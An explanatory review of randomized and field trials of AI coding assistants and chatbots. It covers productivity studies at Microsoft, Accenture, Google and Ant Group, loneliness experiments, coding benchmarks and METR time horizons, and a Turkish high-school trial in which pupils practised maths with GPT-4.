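# Multi-week randomized trials of chatbots and coding assistants, and what they found

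## What lab tests and benchmarks had shown, and what they left out

Since 2022, researchers have run trials that randomly assign who gets a chatbot (a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed messages) or a coding assistant (a program that suggests or writes software), and have followed people through weeks or months of ordinary work and life. One of the best-known results comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It reported that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

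Outside economists who forecast the trial's result predicted that AI would reduce the time taken by 39%, and outside machine learning specialists predicted 38%. Those forecasts were reasonable given the short experiments and coding benchmarks available by early 2025.

### Why chance has to decide

Suppose a company lets its programmers choose whether to use a coding assistant. Over a month, the users take 80 minutes for a typical task and everyone else takes 100. The tool may have saved 20 minutes, or the quicker programmers may also have been the ones who like trying new software, and would have finished first anyway. The second possibility is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who take part differ from those who don't. The company can try to correct for it by comparing programmers of the same age or seniority, but it cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

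In a randomized trial, the company tosses a coin for each programmer to decide who gets the assistant. The coin has no connection with anyone's speed or enthusiasm, so quick and slow programmers are split roughly equally between the two groups. If the groups' average times still differ by 20 minutes, the cause is either the tool or chance differences between the groups. The programmers without the assistant are the control group, which stands in for how the others would have done without it. The difference between the two averages is the average effect, which can hide large differences between people. The company would also see an average saving of 20 minutes if half the staff saved an hour and the other half lost 20 minutes. Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people, as the Berkeley non-profit METR did in its 2025 trial.

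Random assignment is more likely to leave the groups poorly matched with 20 people than with 2,000. The 95% confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty as a range around the measured effect, calculated by a method that would capture the true average effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. A saving of 20 minutes with an interval from 12 to 28 is good evidence that the tool helps. The same saving with an interval from 5 minutes lost to 45 gained is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

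### Timed tasks for programmers

The experiment that did most to set expectations took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, opened its Copilot assistant to the public. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot, which suggests lines and whole functions as the programmer types. The 50 in the control group could search the web as usual. Everyone wrote the same toy web server in JavaScript. This small program reads the text of a page request and returns the text of an answer, without using a real network. Participants were timed until their program first passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see in advance. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more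 than two and a half hours.

Participants who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those who finished without it, a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). Peng and colleagues described this as "55.8% faster", and others adopted the phrase, although finishing in 44% of the time means working at more than twice the speed. Later studies mostly use "speedup" the same way, to mean the percentage of time saved.

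The interval is wide, and many participants dropped out. Only 35 people in each group completed both the task and the survey, so the Copilot group lost 10 of 45 and the control group lost 15 of 50. This attrition partly undoes the randomization, because people who quit are rarely a random sample. If the slowest programmers were the ones who quit, the control group lost more of them, which may have hidden some of Copilot's benefit, but nobody can check whether that happened.

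Peng and colleagues also asked both groups to estimate how much Copilot had helped, or would have helped. The average estimate was 35%, which was lower than the measured effect. Three years later, METR's programmers overestimated how much AI helped them.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the Copilot figure is the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers, and that every later extension to a broader population produced a lower one. One of the lower figures came from *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a Google study by Paradis, Grey and colleagues, who started from the web-server exercise but wanted a task closer to a day's work at the company. They gave 96 Google engineers ten files of unfamiliar code, 474 lines in all, and had them add a service that records messages in Google's internal storage. Half the engineers, chosen at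 random, used three AI features: one completed code, one adjusted pasted code to its surroundings, and one turned plain-English requests into edits.

The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and those without it 114, a saving of about 16%. After adjustment for seniority, daily coding hours and similar traits, the estimated saving was 21%, the figure people quote. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% less time to 3% more. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant by the usual standard, so the gain was probably real but modest, though its size is uncertain. Paradis and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing their own company's tools, that the task had to fit into three hours, and that real work "often has no obvious nor definitive solution".

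The two experiments also differed in who seemed to gain most. Peng and colleagues saw signs that less experienced programmers benefited more. The Google data hint that senior staff did, but the evidence is too weak to count as a finding.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily programmers could extend code that others had written with AI, which earlier teams had not done. The experiment began in late 2024 and had 151 participants over two phases. In the first, programmers added a feature to a web application with or without AI. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI, but this comparison was observational, so selection effects may have affected it. The researchers then randomly assigned the finished code to new programmers, who extended it without AI. The new programmers were about equally quick and wrote code of about equal quality whether or not the original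 programmers had used AI. This offers some reassurance about the code AI helps to write, at least for one application and one further change.

Such results are hard to compare. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies of coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They also found that reported effects were more often positive when based on people's perceptions than when based on objective measures or statistical tests.

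### Fifteen minutes of company

Research on chatbots as companions was similar, but measured mood instead of time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people online in April 2023 and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with an AI that posed as a person, chatting with an actual person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. The average fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the AI companion, and by almost the same amount, from 38.4 to 31.3, among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

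The comparison with human company is weaker than the headline result suggests. De Freitas and colleagues excluded 305 of the 601 participants for failing a comprehension check, and further exclusions left 54 people in the AI group and 46 in the human group. Dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, as attrition can. The results did hold when the team included those who had failed the check, and a larger experiment in May 2024, with 1,381 people, gives stronger evidence that a chatbot can reduce loneliness. A caring chatbot lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not lower it at all. All three ran on the same underlying model, so the relief came from the conversation rather than from spending 15 minutes at a keyboard.

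In one of the experiments, which ran for a week in April 2024, participants chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day while a control group only answered a short loneliness questionnaire. Averaged over the seven days, loneliness was about six points lower after a chat than before it. But 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, no doubt partly because the daily session took the chatbot group 20 minutes and the control group under two. The control group also grew less lonely over the week, at least as fast as the chatbot group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

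The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is fair evidence that people feel better just after a chat. It gives little reason to think that a week of chats left them less lonely than a week of questionnaires would have, and the researchers leave open what happens over much longer periods.

### Benchmarks, then and now

A benchmark tests an AI system without a human user. Researchers run the system on a fixed set of problems and score its answers. In early 2025 a standard benchmark for programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. For each problem, the system receives the code as it stood before a past repair, along with the report that described the fault, and has to write the repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the repair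 earns credit only if it passes every test in two sets that the system has not seen. The old code fails the tests in one set and passes those in the other, so the repair has to fix the fault without breaking what already worked.

METR had a different yardstick. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and ran AI systems on the same ones. For each system they fitted a curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

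$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where *t* is the time a human needs, *p* is the probability that the system succeeds, and α and β are numbers fitted to that system's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half. At that point the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It measures how hard a task the system can manage, in units of human time, and has nothing to do with how long the system itself runs.

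For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that METR's programmers used in 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the horizon fell to 15 minutes at 80% reliability. OpenAI's o3 reached a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes soon afterwards, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Someone reading these numbers in the spring of 2025 could reasonably expect an AI system to complete an hour-long programming task on its own about half the time, and to be a real help with the rest.

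Scores have since risen so far that neither benchmark is a useful measure any more. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark. The company had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10%. Every model OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, a sign that they were in its training data.

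The replacement was a harder test that the data company Scale launched in September 2025. The best model at launch solved 23.3% of the public problems, according to Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Eight months later the top score was 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that figure, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier advice to use the test. By November 2026 developers were quoting scores on newer tests. On FrontierSWE v2, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 led with 49.1%, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. These tests use different problems from those of 2025, so their scores are hardly comparable with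 the earlier ones.

METR's own series ends with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts that model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, about 16 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is four doublings in the thirteen months between the two entries, while the original trend would have given fewer than two. A more exact figure isn't available because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had already conceded that even its enlarged set held relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

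Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

### What neither kind of test could show

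Almost everyone in these experiments was new to the code. Peng's freelancers started from a bare template, and Google's engineers worked with files they had never seen. METR's human times also reflect newcomers. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. A tool that writes competent code in an unfamiliar project can save a newcomer a lot of time, but it may save much less for someone who has maintained the project for years and knows where the fault lies before opening the file.

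Lab tests and benchmarks also treated work as finished once it passed automatic tests, whereas in most jobs a colleague then reads the change and may send it back. METR (2026) later had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written contributions to three projects from SWE-bench, as the news site The Decoder describes. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' verdicts. The AI systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on their ability. But it does suggest that benchmark scores, taken at face value, overstated how much finished work a team would get.

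The experiments also left out people's choice of when to use the tool. At Google the AI group was told to use the features, and De Freitas and colleagues set the length of every chat. Outside the lab, a programmer decides task by task whether to use the assistant, and a lonely person decides whether to open the app or call a friend. People can choose badly, for example by spending 20 minutes trying to get an assistant to do a job they would have finished in 10, and an experiment that makes the choice for them can't measure that.

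The call to the friend also raises the problem of displacement. In their 15-minute experiment in 2023, De Freitas and colleagues told participants to avoid any other social activity while it lasted. This was a sensible way to keep the comparison clean, but it meant that the chatbot could not replace time with other people. Over a month, half an hour a day with a chatbot has to replace some other activity. If it replaces time with other people, someone could feel better after every chat and still end the month lonelier.

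Habits take time to form, too, and the longest of these experiments lasted seven days. Even within that week, loneliness fell more after the chat on the first day than on any later day. Programmers may get better with an assistant as they learn its weaknesses, or they may stop checking what it writes. Somebody who enjoys a chatbot in the first week may be bored with it by the third, or dependent on it. To find out, researchers had to give people the tool for longer and let them use it as they pleased.

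## 2022 to 2024: companies give coding assistants to randomly chosen staff

Microsoft started a randomized trial of Copilot in the first week of September 2022, a few months after the tool opened to the public and before the release of ChatGPT. The consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer ran their own trials in 2023. Each company wanted to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and randomly chose which developers got it first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the companies' records and estimated that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week.

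That is a much smaller effect than Peng and colleagues measured in the lab, where developers wrote a simple web server. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each, compared with 55.8% less in the lab. Cui and colleagues suggest that Copilot may suit some coding tasks better than others, and that developers also do a lot of other work, so they may not spend all the time they save on writing more code.

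The Copilot of 2022 and 2023 was a code-completion tool. Unlike the coding agents of 2026, it could not take on a whole task, run the program and correct its own mistakes. The other workplace trials of those years tested much the same kind of tool, so results from this period are weak evidence of what a developer gains from AI today.

### Three companies, 4,867 developers

Microsoft's trial covered 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States. The company randomized 616 of them individually and the other 1,130 by team, with about six people per team. Half the developers received an email inviting them to sign up for Copilot, and the control group received no invitation. Only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks, but by then developers in the control group had heard of AI coding tools and were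 asking for access. Microsoft agreed and ended the trial early, in April. Most of the useful contrast between the groups therefore came from the last two months of the eight-month trial.

Accenture tried harder to get people to use the tool. From the last week of July 2023, it offered Copilot to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, invited them to online training and asked their managers to encourage them. Take-up passed 60% within a month or two, and the control group got access in December. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers during September and October 2023, team by team in random order. The earliest teams therefore had a head start of about six weeks, but there was no lasting control group.

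Cui and colleagues measured output in pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and coworkers merge it into the product if they approve. The table shows how using Copilot affected the weekly number of pull requests at each company, after some exclusions, such as people who were not developers or already had Copilot.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
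|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept 2022 to April 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Unit of randomization | Person or team | Person | Team (order of invitation) |
| Take-up among those offered Copilot | 44% after 29 weeks | 62% after 21 weeks | Roughly 60 to 70% in the end |
| Weekly pull requests per developer in the control group, before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
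| Effect of using Copilot | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |

Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero, and only narrowly. The intervals are so wide that the large differences between the estimates could easily be chance, though the abstract of the journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* points out that results vary across the experiments. Pull requests are rare and irregular. Microsoft's developers completed none in 63% of weeks, and Accenture's none in 87%. At Accenture, each pull request changes a client's live software and must pass several rounds of review, so an 18% gain there is about one more per developer every ten months.

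Cui and colleagues weighted each company's estimate by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error). The combined figure is 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's estimate gets 64% of the weight, Accenture's 30% and the manufacturer's 6%, although the manufacturer employed 62% of the developers. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because the result depends mainly on 1,521 people at Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker.

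Accenture began a fourth trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who stayed, the estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, so the result is compatible with a large loss or a fair-sized gain. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main result because nobody had recorded when the control group started using Copilot. Including it lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. The reason for leaving it out is sound, and they report its result in full, but the 26% figure excludes the only trial with a negative estimate.

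### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Many people who were offered Copilot never tried it, so the 26% does not describe everyone who received the offer. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this by comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. This preserves the random assignment, but it mixes users with people for whom nothing changed.

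Suppose that developers with an offer complete 106 tasks for every 100 in the control group, an intention-to-treat effect of 6%. Suppose also that 45% of them use the tool, while 5% of the control group get hold of it anyway. The offer has then added 40 users for every 100 people. If it changed nothing for the other 60, those 40 produced the whole gain, and their average gain must be

$$\frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{take-up with the offer} - \text{take-up without it}} = \frac{6\%}{0.45 - 0.05} = 15\%$$

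measured against the control group's average output. Economists call this the local average treatment effect. It applies to the added users, the people who took up the tool because of the offer, and not to those who would have found it anyway or those who refused it.

The calculation assumes that the offer changes output only by getting people to use the tool, and that it discourages nobody who would otherwise have used it. The first assumption seems safe enough at Microsoft, since an email is unlikely to make anyone code faster by itself. It is easier to doubt at Accenture, because a manager who urges the team to try a new tool may also take more interest in how much the team produces. Some of the gain would then come from the manager, but the calculation would count all of it as Copilot's effect.

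The added users' gain may also differ from what everyone else would gain. Cui and colleagues suggest it could be higher if the people who respond to such emails are those with the most to gain, or lower if they are people who write little code. They found no consistent evidence of either.

Dividing by take-up increases the estimate and its margin of error in the same proportion, so it does not strengthen weak evidence. Cui and colleagues report an intention-to-treat effect of 4.7% for Microsoft and Accenture, using only the weeks before the control groups got access. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the interval runs from about −2% to 12% and includes zero. The estimated effect on staff who used the assistant because they were offered it is 20%, and its interval also includes zero. At Microsoft the two estimates are 3.9% and 22%, which implies that the offer raised use by only about 18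 percentage points on average over those 29 weeks.

The 26% estimate is statistically significant because Cui and colleagues also kept the later weeks, when the control groups could use Copilot but fewer of them did, and gave more weight to weeks in which use differed most between the groups. This is a sensible way to handle a trial in which hardly anyone used the tool for the first five months. Without the weighting, though, the combined estimate is 19% with a standard error of 15 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The companies had not registered an analysis plan beforehand, and two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft. A gain is still more likely than not, but the trials leave its size very uncertain.

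The relevant effect depends on the decision. A manager considering licences for a department where use is voluntary should expect something like the intention-to-treat effect. Cui and colleagues warn against relying on take-up rates from 2022, because developers have adopted such tools quickly since then. As more people use a tool, the effect of offering it gets closer to the effect of using it.

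### Newer and longer-serving staff

Only Microsoft supplied data on its developers' length of service and seniority. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median length of service, which is between two and four years. Copilot raised the number of pull requests by an estimated 39% among the newer staff and 13% among the rest. The estimates by grade were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. Both gaps could be due to chance. If Copilot had helped the two groups equally, a gap at least as big as the first would still appear about one time in five, and one at least as big as the second about one time in eight.

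The intention-to-treat estimates show a clearer difference between the groups. Among newer staff, those offered Copilot completed 15% more pull requests than those not offered it, while among longer-serving staff they completed 5% fewer. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But newer staff were also more likely to have started using Copilot by the end of the records (82% against 72%) and more likely to keep using it, so the gap combines how many people used the tool with how much it helped them. The paper's abstract lists greater gains for less experienced developers among its findings. The data suggest this, but the preferred estimates do not establish it.

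Results from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, seemed to show an even sharper divide. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied the launch of the company's in-house assistant, CodeFuse, in September 2023. The paper calls the study a field experiment, but the company did not assign the tool at random. It gave CodeFuse to 335 programmers in two departments, and the researchers compared them with 884 programmers elsewhere who had not heard of it. They matched each user with colleagues of similar past output, grade and experience, then compared how each group's output changed. This method removes fixed differences between the groups, but it would not correct for a busier autumn in the two departments.

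The outcome was the logarithm of lines of code per fortnight. It rose by 0.33 among the users and fell by 0.20 in the comparison group, partly because of a week-long public holiday in October. The paper's text swaps the two groups, but its table is correct. Gambacorta and colleagues read the difference of 0.53 as a gain of about 53%, or 55% after matching. That approximation is accurate only for small changes, and a difference of 0.53 in natural logarithms corresponds to about 70% more code.

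Gambacorta and colleagues found a gain of 67% among programmers with up to a year's experience and no statistically significant gain among the rest. Programmers with over five years' experience asked CodeFuse for help about 450 times in eight weeks, compared with about 900 times for those with under two years, but both groups accepted between 15% and 20% of its suggestions. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that senior staff gained less because they used the tool less, not because it was less useful to them. The data don't establish this, because experienced programmers may have asked only where they expected a good answer, in which case asking twice as often would not have doubled the benefit.

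### What counts of output miss

Ant Group's result also depends heavily on lines of code, the weakest of the common measures. A completion tool makes it easy to add 30 lines where a programmer typing by hand would have reused an existing function and written three. The count is then ten times higher, but the program does the same thing and there is more code to maintain. Gambacorta and colleagues estimate that code taken directly from CodeFuse accounted for 11 to 18 percentage points of the 55% gain. They attribute the rest to programmers spending the time they saved on other code, but they did not measure that time.

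The number of commits, or saved steps in a developer's work, depends on personal habit. One developer may save every ten minutes and another once a day. The number of builds, which turn code into a working program, is also ambiguous. At Accenture, Copilot users ran 92% more builds, but their success rate fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see what broke, in which case the extra builds were extra attempts.

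Pull requests are better, because a colleague usually has to approve them. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's customs keep their size fairly stable. But a developer can submit one piece of work as a single pull request or as three, so a tool that changes how people divide their work will change the count even if they get no more done. Because the trials were randomized, we can tell that Copilot caused the extra pull requests, but not whether they contained extra work. The raw counts also call for some caution, since one Microsoft developer had 892 pull requests in a single week, presumably from a script.

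The evidence on quality is limited but mildly reassuring. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% with Copilot. Comments, conflicts with other people's code and time to completion did not clearly change.

Two of the researchers behind the company trials later measured how much of the extra code reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After adopting code completion, developers wrote 228% more lines of code but made only 36% more commits and issued 10% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The study was not randomized, so some of the increase may reflect developers adopting a tool just as they start a new project. The researchers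 checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to bottlenecks. A completion tool does not review the code, fit it together or decide that it is ready, so people still have to. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, the two would work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 means that extra code is of little use without extra human attention. Some of the added lines may also have been padding. Either way, the gain measured in lines of code was more than 20 times as large as the gain measured in releases.

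There is a little evidence against the worry about splitting. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, examined two open-source AI projects in which monthly merged pull requests grew 21-fold and 18-fold as AI tools spread. The typical pull request stayed about the same size. But both projects were also gaining contributors every month, and there was no comparison group, so the growth doesn't measure AI's effect.

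ANZ Bank in Australia avoided the counting problem by timing its engineers. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week trial with around 100 engineers, divided into a Copilot group and a control group that were given the same Python challenges. According to Finextra's *GitHub Copilot gives ANZ engineers productivity boost*, the Copilot group finished 42% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. Six weeks is long for such a study, but the engineers were solving exercises, so the 42% should be compared with the lab results and not with the 26% from ordinary work.

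Copilot's benefits were uneven when ANZ extended it beyond its first, enthusiastic users. Tim Hogarth, the bank's chief technology officer and a co-author of the trial, said at a 2024 event that the bank had not settled on a way to measure the tool's collective value, according to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*.

### Diaries beside activity logs

In the summer of 2023, Butler, Suh and colleagues at Microsoft recruited 228 engineers for the trial reported in *Dear Diary* (2024). They set aside those who already used Copilot and randomly divided the rest. For three weeks, the treatment group had Copilot and the control group was supposed to avoid all generative AI. Everyone received a daily message asking about their work and how productive they had felt. With the participants' consent, the researchers also collected activity logs from the trial and the six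 weeks before it, so they could compare the logs with the daily answers.

The treatment group's average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their average agreement that such tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. In the logs, Copilot had no significant effect on code changes, pull requests or time spent programming.

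The trial was too small to show that the developers were fooling themselves. Only 106 people remained in the final analysis: 35 in the treatment group, 29 in the control group and 42 existing users. Some were on holiday or on call for part of the three weeks. A gain of the size Cui and colleagues estimated could easily have gone unnoticed in the logs of the 64 people in the treatment and control groups. Butler and colleagues also suspect that three weeks was too short. They cite Microsoft research on another of its assistants, in which people took about 11 weeks to report being more productive.

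A quarter of the control group also tried generative AI and a quarter of the treatment group never did, both against instructions. Butler and colleagues excluded these people. Keeping them, as in an intention-to-treat analysis, would have diluted the effect, because the groups' rates of AI use differed by only 50 percentage points, but excluding them undid some of the randomization. The researchers had balanced the groups by gender, for example, but ended up with 10 women among 35 people in one group and 3 among 29 in the other.

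After three weeks with Copilot, developers agreed more strongly that they had a unique set of technical skills, with the average rising from 4.22 to 4.46. The control group's average rose from 4.23 to 4.46, so Copilot does not explain the increase. Without a control group, the study might have credited AI with making programmers more confident. The figures for liking and usefulness compare the treatment group only with its own earlier answers, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two groups' changes.

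The abstract also wrongly states that 84% of participants reported positive changes in how they worked. According to the body of the paper, the researchers picked out 129 points from 99 written answers, and 84% of those points were positive. One person could make several points. The treatment group had only 35 people, so many of the answers must have come from existing users, who had chosen Copilot for themselves.

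The diaries are more useful for showing what people did with the tool. Many used it in place of a web search, which few had expected, or to write documentation and repetitive code. One developer reported a 50% gain in productivity, while another wrote, "It slows me down and gets in the way." Several complained that suggestions looked right but contained subtle errors, and that checking them took up the time saved. People with access reported no AI use on 44% of the days they described, often because they spent the day in meetings, on email or on design. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers spent 21% of their working time coding. At that share, a tool that halved coding time would free only about a tenth of the week, which helps explain why gains were so much smaller in the workplace than in the lab.

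### The evidence since

The number of studies has grown quickly, but few follow developers for long. Of the 45 papers on coding assistants in Wittig and colleagues' 2026 review, 34 collected data on a single occasion and only six were long-term studies.

The finding that perceptions are more favourable than objective measures is based on 167 results. Of the 90 that measured perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of the 77 that used objective measures. Part of the gap may come from how researchers word their questions. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, so a questionnaire made up of such items will rarely record a loss. Developers were much more critical of the tools themselves. Of the eight results on how they judged the AI, mostly on its accuracy,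 five were negative.

A tally like this doesn't account for the size of each effect, and it counts a survey of 20 people the same as a trial of 2,000. Still, it suggests that the gains in the company trials were not peculiar to those three firms. A meta-analysis of 29 studies that Li and colleagues cite also suggests this. It found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

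The review only partly supports the link between experience and gains found at Microsoft and Ant Group. Junior developers usually gained. For senior developers, some studies found smaller gains, some found none, one found that only experienced people benefited, and another found that their productivity fell. Few researchers examined why. Wittig and colleagues listed 44 factors that might explain such differences, including task difficulty and familiarity with the project, and 21 of them appeared in a single paper, METR's 2025 trial.

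## 2023 to 2025: chatbots as tutor, business adviser and therapist

The workplace trials of Copilot measured how much code developers produced while they had the tool, but not how well they worked after losing it or whether it improved outcomes such as income or health. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers addressed these gaps with chatbots in other fields. In Turkey, pupils took an exam without AI straight after practising with it. In Kenya, researchers tracked the revenue of small businesses, and in the United States they tracked the symptoms of people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.

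### Exams without the tool

Measuring what pupils have learned from working with a chatbot requires testing them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

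The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three conditions that differed only in how students practiced. The assignment was as random as the timetable and a stock of 52 laptops allowed. The control classes had their notes and textbook. Other classes also got GPT Base, a plain chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest got GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. The instructions included the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and directed the model to give hints but never the full answer.

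The main analysis covers 839 pupils in ordinary classes, to which the school had already assigned them at random. The table shows marks out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals for the differences.

| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Difference with GPT Base | +13.7 (7.6 to 19.8) | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| Difference with GPT Tutor | +36.1 (29.8 to 42.4) | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

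GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17% relative to the control group, which had only a textbook. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but did not raise exam scores. These percentages are large partly because the control group's marks were low.

The pupils misjudged the chatbots' effect on them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

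Pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so the trial does not show whether anyone's mathematics was worse a month later. A single session could in principle have revealed the loss, but repeated sessions also showed how habits developed. Over the term, pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and more often asked for help or tried their own answer. Most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the solution, from the first session to the last.

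Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss. The pupils might have learned GPT-4's mistakes, or they might have used it as a "crutch" and copied its answers without working through the problems. When the researchers put the pupils' most frequent message, "What is the answer?", to GPT Base ten times for each of 57 problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

Two findings favour the explanation that pupils used GPT-4 as a crutch. On problems where GPT-4 often reasoned wrongly, pupils did worse in practice but not measurably worse on the matching exam problem. If they had learned a wrong method, they would have done worse on the exam problem too. GPT-4's arithmetic errors also lowered practice marks about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils who read the working should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

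The evidence for copying is good but not conclusive. In the same analysis, on problems that GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base raised practice marks by 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. GPT Base lowered exam marks on those problems by 3.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is not distinguishable from zero. Some of the loss may therefore have come from the chatbot's errors. GPT Tutor's better result does not show how much of the loss came from copying and how much from errors, because GPT Tutor was both more accurate than GPT Base and less likely to give answers away.

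Current models solve school problems like these almost every time, which should remove any harm from wrong answers but also makes copying more rewarding. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used different versions of the models, even though GPT-4 is much better at reasoning than GPT-3.5. The comparison predates large improvements in the models, but it suggests that students don't automatically learn more from a more capable one.

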